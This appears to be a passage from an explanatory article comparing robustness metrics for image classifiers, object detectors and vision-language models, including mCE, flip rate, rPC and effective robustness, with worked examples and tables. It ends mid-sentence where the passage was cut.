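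Dividing by AlexNet's errors can change how networks rank. Suppose a benchmark had only these two corruptions. Network A misclassifies 30% of the brightness images and 80% of the noisy ones, and network B misclassifies 36% and 72%. B makes fewer errors on average, 54% against 55%, but after the division A ranks ahead, with an mCE of 69.9 against 70.9.

The weights also have to stay fixed for scores from different papers to be comparable. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates to six decimal places. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) specifies whose AlexNet figures and whose version of the data it used. Next to the mCE, it also reports the plain average error, which doesn't depend on the weights.

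### Subtracting the clean error first

The mCE mixes two things, how accurate a network is in general and how much accuracy it loses to corruption. A network that makes few errors on clean images can have a good mCE even if its errors rise steeply on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore propose a second measure, which subtracts the clean error rate from both parts:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet)

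The average over the 15 corruptions is the **relative mCE**. A value above 100 means that the network's error rate rises more than AlexNet's. The 2019 results follow, with the networks in rough order of age and size. The last column is the mean flip rate from ImageNet-P, for which lower is also better.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
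| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell by almost half and the mCE by nearly a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy explains most of the improvement on corrupted images, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". This conclusion applies only to that period. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but does better on both corruption measures, and the two ResNeXt networks do better than ResNet-50 on all three measures.

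ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 also supports no claim stronger than "barely changed". The weights are more uneven in the relative mCE than in the mCE because it divides by the rise in AlexNet's error rate. That rise is 13.0 points for brightness and 48.8 for impulse noise, so a point of brightness error counts nearly four times as much. ResNet-50's two worst relative scores are 146 for elastic stretching and 132 for JPEG compression, which both raise AlexNet's error rate comparatively little. Its scores on the other 13 corruptions average 99.8. SqueezeNet, a small network designed to save memory, scores 229 on JPEG compression, which accounts for almost half of the amount by which its relative mCE exceeds 100.

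### One pair of networks, two verdicts

Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's raw error rate for every corruption, so we can calculate ResNet-50's error rates from its corruption errors, and then the robustness scores of both networks. In fog, for instance, AlexNet is wrong 81.9% of the time and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66, so ResNet-50 is wrong 0.66 × 81.9% = 54.1% of the time. It is right 45.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% on clean images, which gives R = 0.60. The published corruption errors are whole numbers, so the last digit of these results is uncertain.

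| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | AlexNet R | ResNet-50 R | AlexNet rise (points) | ResNet-50 rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 76.6 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 73.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 39.1 | 49.6 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54.1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 38.4 | 30.2 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32.2 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 13.0 | 8.3 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 54.9 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.1 | 31.0 |
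| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 46.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Mean of all 15 | 78.9 | 61.0 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 35.4 | 37.1 |

ResNet-50 is clearly more robust than AlexNet by the robustness score, keeping an average of 51% of its clean accuracy compared with AlexNet's 37%. AlexNet is slightly more robust by the rise in error, which is 35.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 37.1 for ResNet-50. The two measures use the same four numbers but rank the networks differently, both on average and on most of the 15 individual corruptions. ResNet-50's error rises more than AlexNet's on ten of the corruptions, but its robustness score is lower only on elastic stretching.

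The disagreement comes from the starting points. The rise in error is the same as the loss of accuracy, and the loss of accuracy is the clean accuracy times the relative loss:

A_clean − A_φ = A_clean × (1 − R)

The accuracy lost is clean accuracy times relative loss, which is 56.5 × 0.63 for AlexNet and 76.1 × 0.49 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 35% higher than AlexNet's and its relative loss is only 22% lower, so its product is slightly larger. The measures will rank two networks in opposite orders whenever the better one's advantage in clean accuracy outweighs its advantage in relative loss.

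Subtraction penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. If a corruption were so severe that neither network ever gave a right answer, AlexNet would lose 56.5 points and ResNet-50 would lose 76.1, even though both would have a robustness score of 0.

Dividing errors instead of accuracies would make ResNet-50 look much worse. Corruption multiplies its error rate by about 2.6 and AlexNet's by only 1.8, because ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on clean images.

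Which measure to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing a network for a camera that always produces bad images needs only the accuracy on those images, which is 39% for ResNet-50 and 21% for the other network. Someone deciding whether to buy a better camera needs the difference in points, because it gives the number of extra right answers per hundred images. The robustness score measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps, and is the better measure for comparing networks that start from very different accuracies.

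### Whether predictions stay the same

ImageNet-P drops accuracy altogether. Its items are short sequences of more than 30 frames, each made from one ImageNet photograph. In a translation sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly tilts, brightens or fills with snow. There are ten such perturbations, all mild. The **flip probability** is the share of neighbouring frames on which the network's top prediction differs:

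FP = P( f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) )

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noise frame with the clean first frame, because noise frames don't form a natural progression. Dividing the network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging the ten flip rates gives the mean flip rate. They also compare the network's five highest-ranked labels from frame to frame, for applications that show users a list.

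The formula for flip probability doesn't use the true label. A network that labels a toucan as a pelican in every frame has a flip probability of 0, while one that switches to the correct label halfway through has a flip probability above 0. Flip probability therefore measures robustness of predictions in Tibo and colleagues' sense.

The measure is still informative because the changes between frames are too small to change a competent observer's answer. When an object slowly grows or shrinks in the picture, AlexNet's prediction changes between 23.5% of pairs of neighbouring frames, and ResNet-18's between 15.6%.

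Networks can also rank differently on stability than on accuracy under corruption. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate. Part of any such difference may come from the weights given to the perturbations, which are even more uneven than in the mCE. AlexNet's flip probability is 4.9% for brightness and 30.1% for shot noise, so dividing by it makes one extra flip in a brightness sequence count about six times as much as one in a shot noise sequence.

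Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated. The fine-tuning reduced the flip probability by 41% on a small-image version of ImageNet-P. Apparently, a defence that fails against determined attackers can still make a network's answers more stable under common perturbations, which bears on the dispute about whether resistance to attacks and resistance to common perturbations are independent.

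### ImageNet-C with current models

The 2019 scores are now far out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks trained on huge image collections. Its authors froze each network, trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet, and tested it on ImageNet-C:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
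| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

The five networks' clean accuracies are within two points of each other, but their mCEs range from 19.6 to 33.0. Clean accuracy therefore explains very little of the difference between them, though it explained most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet. If each network's errors are roughly even across the 15 corruptions, DINOv3 gets about 15% of corrupted images wrong and has a robustness score of about 0.96, while SigLIP 2 scores about 0.86. These are estimates, because the average error can't be calculated from the mCE alone.

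Researchers still use the benchmark for smaller networks too. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports that a network with 57 million parameters scores 42.5 on ImageNet-C, nearly the same as the 42.6 scored by one with 99 million.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean, so blur and noise were largely new to a network trained on them. Current networks train on images scraped from the web, such as the LAION collection, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A good score may only show that the network's training data contained similar corruptions.

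Training on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C matters much more for some uses of the score than for others. It is a problem for researchers who want to judge how networks cope with unfamiliar corruptions, but not for a carmaker that only wants to know how a classifier performs in fog.

The proposed replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other images. The rest are digital glitches, bent vertical lines, overlapping geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels, with the hardest set so that either people or a mid-sized network does no better than chance. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 to make the task manageable for human volunteers. They report plain accuracy, with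 no reference network.

The best listed network, a large one called EVA, got 67.5% right on average. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, got 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 19.9%. The best human volunteer got 55.2% and the average volunteer 47.0%, with each image shown for 2.5 seconds. How people compared with the networks depended on the distortion. The best volunteer did better than every listed network on the mosaics but far worse than the best networks on the checkerboards.

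The distortions leave enough information for a correct answer. After Li and colleagues trained one network directly on them, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the bent lines.

The network in the training experiment has a robustness score of 57.3 / 99.8 = 0.57, which is its accuracy on LAION-C divided by its clean accuracy on the same 16 classes. The main results instead list LAION-C accuracy next to accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a much harder task. Dividing by that accuracy, 88.6%, would wrongly give 0.65. The score of 0.57 is still uncertain, because the level-by-level results for the shapes and the patches don't match the averages given elsewhere in the paper. Using the level-by-level results would lower it to 0.52.

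### New reference models

For vision-language models, which answer questions about images, AlexNet can't serve as the reference because it only assigns ImageNet labels. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines the mCE with any baseline the tester chooses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses the tested model with the lowest clean accuracy. This is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions. An mCE of 85 on one therefore can't be compared with an mCE of 85 on the other, or with any score on ImageNet-C.

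Saxena and colleagues also report a measure that divides by the model's own results. Many questions can be answered without the image, from the wording and general knowledge alone, so they first measure accuracy with the image removed, A_∅. The relative corruption error is then

RCE = (A_clean − A_φ) / (A_clean − A_∅)

RCE equals one minus the chance-corrected robustness score, with chance accuracy replaced by the model's accuracy without the image. An RCE of 100% means that the model is no more accurate with the corrupted image than with no image. Despite the similar name, RCE is not the relative measure from 2019.

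The two measures rank two InternVL3.5 models in opposite order on MMBench. The 8B model has the better mCE (81.2, against 92.0 for the 14B model), but the 14B model has the better mean RCE (6.0%, against 6.5%). The cause is the same as with AlexNet and ResNet-50. The 14B model loses fewer points on average (about 2.7, against about 3.3 for the 8B model), but it gets more questions wrong to begin with.

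On MMMU-Pro, the RCE becomes unstable because the images help so little. Qwen3-VL-4B gets 31.5% of the 532 questions right with images and 24.4% without, a difference of about 38 questions. Its mean RCE is −6.8%, which Saxena and colleagues describe as corruptions improving its performance. The improvement averages about half a percentage point of accuracy, or fewer than three questions, so it could easily be chance.

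Their results also cast doubt on the severity scale. On MMBench, the mildest level of glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the most severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. The mildest glass blur even did more damage than the strongest. An average over severities assumes only that each level deserves equal weight, but a tester who checks a model at the strongest level and assumes milder levels do less damage could miss its worst failure.

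## Object detection in bad weather, where equal losses give unequal ratios

An object detector locates the objects in an image and names them. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, measured how well detectors do this in snow, fog and other poor conditions, with self-driving cars in mind. They used the 15 corruptions and five severities of ImageNet-C. Like Laugros and colleagues that year, they divided each model's performance on corrupted images by its own performance on clean ones, without using a reference network.

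The Robust Detection Benchmark consists of three altered datasets. Pascal-C and COCO-C are based on two standard collections of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C is based on street scenes.

### Average precision, mPC and rPC

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The box is correct if its label is right and it fits the true box closely enough. Testers measure the fit by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If each box has an area of 100 and the detector's box has the right shape but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the value is 75 / 125 = 0.6.

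A detector could find nearly everything by drawing thousands of boxes, so testers measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. **Average precision** (AP) is precision averaged over all levels of recall and then over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Pascal-C, a box must have an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with a real object to count as correct. On the other two datasets, AP is averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An AP of 80 on Pascal therefore can't be compared with an AP of 36 on COCO.

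This benchmark uses AP instead of accuracy. Boxes drawn at random have an AP close to 0, so chance barely inflates low scores, unlike in classification.

Let P_{c,s} be a detector's AP on corruption c at severity s. The **mean performance under corruption** (mPC) averages over the N_s severities and the N_c corruptions:

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_{c,s}

The **relative performance under corruption** (rPC) divides this by the AP on clean images:

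rPC = mPC / P_clean

The rPC is the mean of the robustness scores for the individual corruptions. Every term in the average has the same denominator, so it makes no difference whether one divides before or after averaging:

rPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c R_c = R_S / N_c

Here R_c is the robustness score for corruption c, averaged over its severities, and R_S is the sum of these scores, as Laugros and colleagues defined it. For example, if a detector's AP falls from 40 to 30 in fog and to 10 in noise, its mPC is 20 and its rPC is 50%, which equals the mean of its two robustness scores, 0.75 and 0.25. Over 15 corruptions, an rPC of 50% corresponds to an R_S of 7.5. ImageNet-C's mean corruption error can't be computed from the average error alone, because it divides by AlexNet's errors, which differ from one corruption to the next.

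### A loss of 18 points

Michaelis and colleagues tested nine ready-made detectors on COCO-C. A detector has a backbone, the network that turns the image into features, and a head, which uses those features to place and label boxes around objects. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC (%) | Points lost | rPC if the loss were 18 (%) |
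|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 | 18.1 | 50.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2 | 17.6 | 53.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5 | 17.8 | 55.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, larger | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 56.4 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, larger | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7 | 17.9 | 64.4 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1 | 17.8 | 49.4 |
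| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1 | 18.6 | 51.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 | 20.3 | 55.4 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 56.3 |

Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector of the time, keeps 64.7% of its clean AP, and Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 keeps 50.2%. Yet both lose about 18 points. The ratios differ because the same loss is a smaller part of a larger number. If a corruption takes d points from every model, then A_φ = A_clean − d, and

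R = (A_clean − d) / A_clean = 1 − d / A_clean

For a fixed loss d, the ratio R rises with clean performance. When d = 18, the formula gives 50.4% at a clean AP of 36.3 and 64.4% at 50.6, very close to the measured values. The effect is larger for detectors with lower clean AP, because one more point of clean AP adds about d / A_clean² to the ratio. That is 1.4 percentage points for the first detector and 0.7 for the second.

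Hybrid Task Cascade's AP is 14.3 points higher than the other detector's on clean images and 14.5 points higher on corrupted ones. One can describe it as better by about the same margin on both, with no special resistance to corruption, or as keeping a larger share of its clean AP under corruption. Its higher rPC can't settle whether it is more robust, because any improvement that carries over in full to corrupted images raises the ratio.

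Some improvements on clean images are smaller on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN has the same ResNet-50 backbone as the first detector in the table but a more elaborate head. It gains 4.9 points on clean images and only 2.5 on corrupted ones, so its ratio stays at 50.2%. If it had lost 18 points like the others, its ratio would have been 56.3%. The larger ResNeXt backbone gives Faster R-CNN 5.0 more points on clean images and 5.2 more on corrupted ones. Cascade Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt score almost the same on clean images, at 41.2 and 41.3, so the gap between their ratios reflects a 2.7-point difference on corrupted images.

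Michaelis and colleagues explain that a better head can't recover information the backbone has already lost. In a further test that supports this explanation, they gave Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone deformable convolutions, which are filters that can adapt their shape to an object. This detector scored 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 on corrupted ones, while Cascade R-CNN, with the plain backbone and a better head, scored 40.4 and 20.1.

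The loss is constant only over a narrow range of clean AP, since a detector with a clean AP of 15 can't lose 18 points. Michaelis and colleagues found that blur was an exception even among the backbones. The loss also depends on the dataset. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 has almost the same clean AP on Cityscapes as on COCO (36.4 against 36.3), but on Cityscapes it loses 24.2 points and its rPC is only 33.4%. This may be because Cityscapes contains many small objects.

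### Ranking by mPC, and a detector that would win on the ratio

The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, but anyone who submits one must also report clean AP and rPC. Michaelis and colleagues want the two extra numbers so that readers can distinguish general improvements in detection from improvements in resistance to corruption. Any two of the three numbers determine the third, so the rule in effect makes developers publish clean and corrupted performance together.

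Their training experiment shows how ranking by rPC could go wrong. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs, on stylized ones, and on both together. They made the stylized images with style transfer, which keeps the content of a photograph but gives it the texture of another picture, here a randomly chosen painting. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on such images rely less on texture and more on shape.

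| Dataset | Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| Pascal | Stylized | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 |
| Pascal | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9 |
| COCO | Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| COCO | Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6 |
| COCO | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |
| Cityscapes | Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
| Cityscapes | Stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5 |
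| Cityscapes | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4 |

On every dataset, training on stylized images alone gives the highest rPC, and training on the mixture gives the highest mPC. On COCO, the detector trained only on stylized images has an rPC of 65.6%, which would rank it above Hybrid Task Cascade. But its AP on corrupted images is 14.1, less than half of Hybrid Task Cascade's 32.7 and lower than the same detector gets with ordinary training. Ranking by points lost would also favor this detector, because it loses the fewest, 7.4.

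The mixture is a clearer success. On Cityscapes it lowers the score on clean images by 0.1 points and raises the score on corrupted ones by 5.0, so almost none of the rise in rPC from 33.4% to 47.4% comes from the smaller denominator. On COCO it lowers the clean score by 1.7 points and raises the corrupted score by 2.2.

### Real rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues also tested whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a collection of driving videos, and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. They kept the three test sets the same size because AP tends to fall as a test set grows, so a ratio between sets of different sizes would be misleading. In a separate experiment, they trained on daytime images and tested on nighttime ones.

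| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylized training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| Rain | 27.6 (99.3%) | 21.0 (100.5%) | 28.0 (101.1%) |
| Snow | 23.6 (84.9%) | 18.7 (89.5%) | 24.2 (87.4%) |
| Day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Night | 21.5 (71.7%) | 16.8 (70.0%) | 22.5 (75.0%) |

The percentages are ratios to the score in clear weather or daytime. Two of the rain ratios exceed 100%, but the rainy images show different scenes from the clear ones, so this doesn't mean that rain helps detection. Michaelis and colleagues also note that many of the rainy images show only a wet road.

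The mixture beats ordinary training in all three conditions, but by only 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. The improvement is much larger in the densest fog of the Foggy Cityscapes dataset, where AP rises from 18.7 to 26.2. That fog is computer-generated, though it is more realistic than the benchmark's own. As Michaelis and colleagues say, the results suggest a link between artificial corruptions and real weather, but the evidence from real photographs is weak.

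*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) studied detectors that search drone images for missing people. On artificially darkened images, training on milder darkness raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, but the improvement didn't transfer to real night images. In 300 of those, the detectors had found only 2 of 759 people. An operator would have no warning, because a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks the same as an empty one.

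### The same ratio under other names

Many later benchmarks use the ratio, often without the name rPC. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) calls it the resilience rate and tests detectors that merge the views from several cameras on a car into a single map seen from above. Its performance measure combines AP with errors in position, size, direction and speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to systems that combine cameras with laser scanners, and calls it the resilience score. The abbreviation mRR originally stood for "mean resilience rate", but a 2025 survey, *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving*, expands it as "Mean Relative Robustness". Vinaykumar and Kamasani report the relative loss, which is one minus the ratio, because their two datasets differ in difficulty.

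Multiplying the ratio by the clean score recovers the average performance under corruption:

| Benchmark | Model | Clean score | Ratio (%) | Score under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBEV | BEVFormer-S (small) | 0.262 | 76.9 | 0.20 |
| RoboBEV | BEVFormer (small) | 0.479 | 59.1 | 0.28 |
| RoboBEV | DETR3D | 0.422 | 70.8 | 0.30 |
| RoboBEV | Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55.0 | 0.30 |
| MSC-Bench | MapTR | 62.5 | 55.9 | 34.9 |
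| MSC-Bench | HIMap | 74.3 | 50.3 | 37.4 |

BEVFormer-S, a version of BEVFormer that ignores earlier video frames, has the highest resilience rate of all the detectors in the 2023 study, but it still performs worse than the full version under corruption. In MSC-Bench, HIMap has the lowest ratio of four programs that draw road maps, but the highest average score on corrupted data. Liu and colleagues say that MapTR outperforms HIMap, which is true only of the ratio.

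DETR3D and Sparse4D show the opposite of the COCO pattern. Their average scores under corruption are practically equal, so the model with the higher clean score has the lower ratio. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, an extended version of the 2023 study, that better clean performance does not necessarily bring better relative robustness. The two models also differ by condition in ways that would matter to a buyer. DETR3D scores higher in the dark (0.279 against 0.251) and Sparse4D scores higher in snow (0.226 against 0.191), although DETR3D has the higher ratio in both.

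Researchers still disagree about which number measures robustness. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that a higher mPC doesn't necessarily make a detector more robust, since its performance may fall faster than a weaker detector's. They use rPC instead, but one of their results shows that rPC can rise while mPC falls. Training a detector on mosaics of four images lowered its clean AP from 76.1 to 74.4 and its mPC from 39.9 to 39.1, but raised its rPC from 52.5% to 52.6%. Replacing the detector's ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T also lowered clean AP slightly, to 75.0, but raised mPC to 47.8, so in that case the higher rPC of 63.8% reflects a real gain.

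In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) divide accuracy under corruption by clean accuracy. A video classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the length and frame rate of its input clips, so they consider it unfair to compare models with different settings by absolute accuracy. They still rank models by mPC, the mean accuracy under corruption, which is not divided by clean accuracy.

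*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for sensor failures, reverses the direction of rPC. It measures performance by error size, so its rPC is the error under failure divided by the clean error, and lower is better.

Other recent benchmarks don't report the ratio. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) gives clean AP and mPC separately for infrared detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) compares 61 detectors by their AP on whichever corruption harms them most, and finds that this worst-case AP has improved more slowly over the years than clean AP.

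*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by subtracting a model's score under corruption from its clean score. It compares 11 models that plan a car's path from camera images, scored from 0 to 100. Clean scores were a poor guide to performance in snow, where 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. A small drop was also a poor guide to performance under corruption. Under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, a version of the model NoRD lost only 0.3 points on average, the least of the 11. But it started from 76.6, while most of the others started near 90, and it had the lowest average score under these corruptions.

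## 204 ImageNet classifiers measured against a trend line

A robustness score tends to rise with clean accuracy, as it did for the COCO detectors that all lost about 18 points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) sought to correct for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They estimated the accuracy that networks with a given clean accuracy usually reach on a different test set, then compared each network's actual accuracy on that set with the estimate.

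The study covers 204 ready-made ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. It lists 78 standard networks, trained only on ImageNet's usual training images with no special effort at robustness, 86 with some robustness treatment, such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. (These counts add up to only 194.)

Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic shifts, which means that someone edited the images, for example by adding noise or an attack. The study's main interest is in seven natural shifts, whose test sets contain unmodified images from other sources:

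- ImageNetV2, for which other researchers repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes
- single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
- the same two collections with up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, where a classifier gets credit only if it labels every frame correctly
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified

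People had checked the labels in these sets, and people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. An ideal classifier could therefore keep nearly all its accuracy.

### Clean accuracy as a confounder

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. The first falls from 0.80 accuracy on the standard test set to 0.75 on the shifted one, and the second falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5, so they would call the first more robust. The first also has the higher robustness score, 0.94 (0.75 / 0.80) compared with 0.84 (0.76 / 0.90).

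Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, a variable that affects two others and can make them look connected when they aren't. Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between a network's accuracy on video frames and its accuracy on images with altered colours. More accurate networks do better on both, so the two would be correlated even if resistance to colour changes didn't improve accuracy on video. After allowing for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, although differences in how the two teams prepared the videos may explain part of the gap.

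Any correction for clean accuracy assumes a relationship between clean and perturbed accuracy in ordinary networks. Subtracting perturbed accuracy from clean accuracy assumes that these networks all lose the same number of points, and the robustness score assumes that they all keep the same share of their accuracy. Taori and colleagues instead estimated the relationship from the standard networks.

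### The logit scale and the fitted line

Suppose each network is a point on a chart, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test set, A_shift, on the vertical one. The standard networks lie close to a curve. It becomes nearly straight after converting both accuracies to logits:

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 50% has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, and 90% has odds of 9 and a logit of about 2.2. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, which raises the logit by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

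Taori and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logits of the standard networks alone. With slope w and intercept b, the predicted accuracy on the shifted set for a network with clean accuracy x is

β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into an accuracy. **Effective robustness** is the actual accuracy minus the predicted one:

ρ = A_shift − β(A_clean)

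A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one above the line has a positive value, in percentage points.

If the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, for example, a network with a clean accuracy of 0.60 goes from a logit of 0.41 to −0.09, which is an accuracy of about 0.48. A network with a clean accuracy of 0.90 goes from 2.20 to 1.70, or about 0.85. Both networks lie on the line, so both have zero effective robustness, but their robustness scores are 0.79 and 0.94.

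The scores differ because the line lowers each network's odds by the same factor, k = e^(−0.5) = 0.61. Solving for the accuracy and dividing by A_clean gives

R = k / ( 1 − (1 − k) · A_clean )

which rises from 0.61 for a network that is almost always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. Along this line the score depends only on clean accuracy. The loss in points isn't constant either, at about 12 for the weaker network and 5 for the stronger.

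*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) gives a line fitted to the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues collected. The line has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, and predicts average accuracy on five natural shifts. The paper studies CLIP-type networks, which learn from images paired with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "an image of a lion". The last three columns below are calculated from the paper's rounded accuracies and this line.

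| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on five shifts (%) | R | Predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary classifier | ImageNet | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | 30 | 0 |
| ViT-B-16, ordinary classifier | ImageNet | 80 | 41 | 0.51 | 39 | +2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | ImageNet images with their web titles | 25 | 9 | 0.36 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | OpenAI's unreleased collection | 60 | 44 | 0.73 | 23 | +21 |
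| The same, trained further on ImageNet | Both | 76 | 43 | 0.57 | 35 | +8 |

The three networks trained only on ImageNet images are within two points of the trend line, while their robustness scores range from 0.36 to 0.51. By both measures, CLIP trained on OpenAI's data is much more robust than any of them. Crabbé and colleagues say that the two measures lead to similar insights about the networks they studied.

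### Effective robustness without a benefit

The last row of the table shows the effect of training the CLIP network further on ImageNet. Its effective robustness fell from 21 points to 8 and its robustness score from 0.73 to 0.57. But its accuracy on the shifted images hardly changed and its accuracy on ordinary images rose by 16 points, so most users would prefer the further-trained network.

The opposite can also happen, when a treatment raises effective robustness but lowers accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, **relative robustness**:

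τ = A_shift(treated network) − A_shift(same network without the treatment)

Despite its name, relative robustness is a difference, not a ratio, and it doesn't use clean accuracy. The paper considers a treatment useful only if both effective robustness and relative robustness are positive.

On the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the effective robustness of all the adversarially trained networks averaged +6.7 points. For the ResNet-50 networks among them, effective robustness averaged +4.3 points but relative robustness averaged −8.5, so an ordinary network would have been right more often on the same frames.

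The two measures are connected. If the untreated network lies on the line, then

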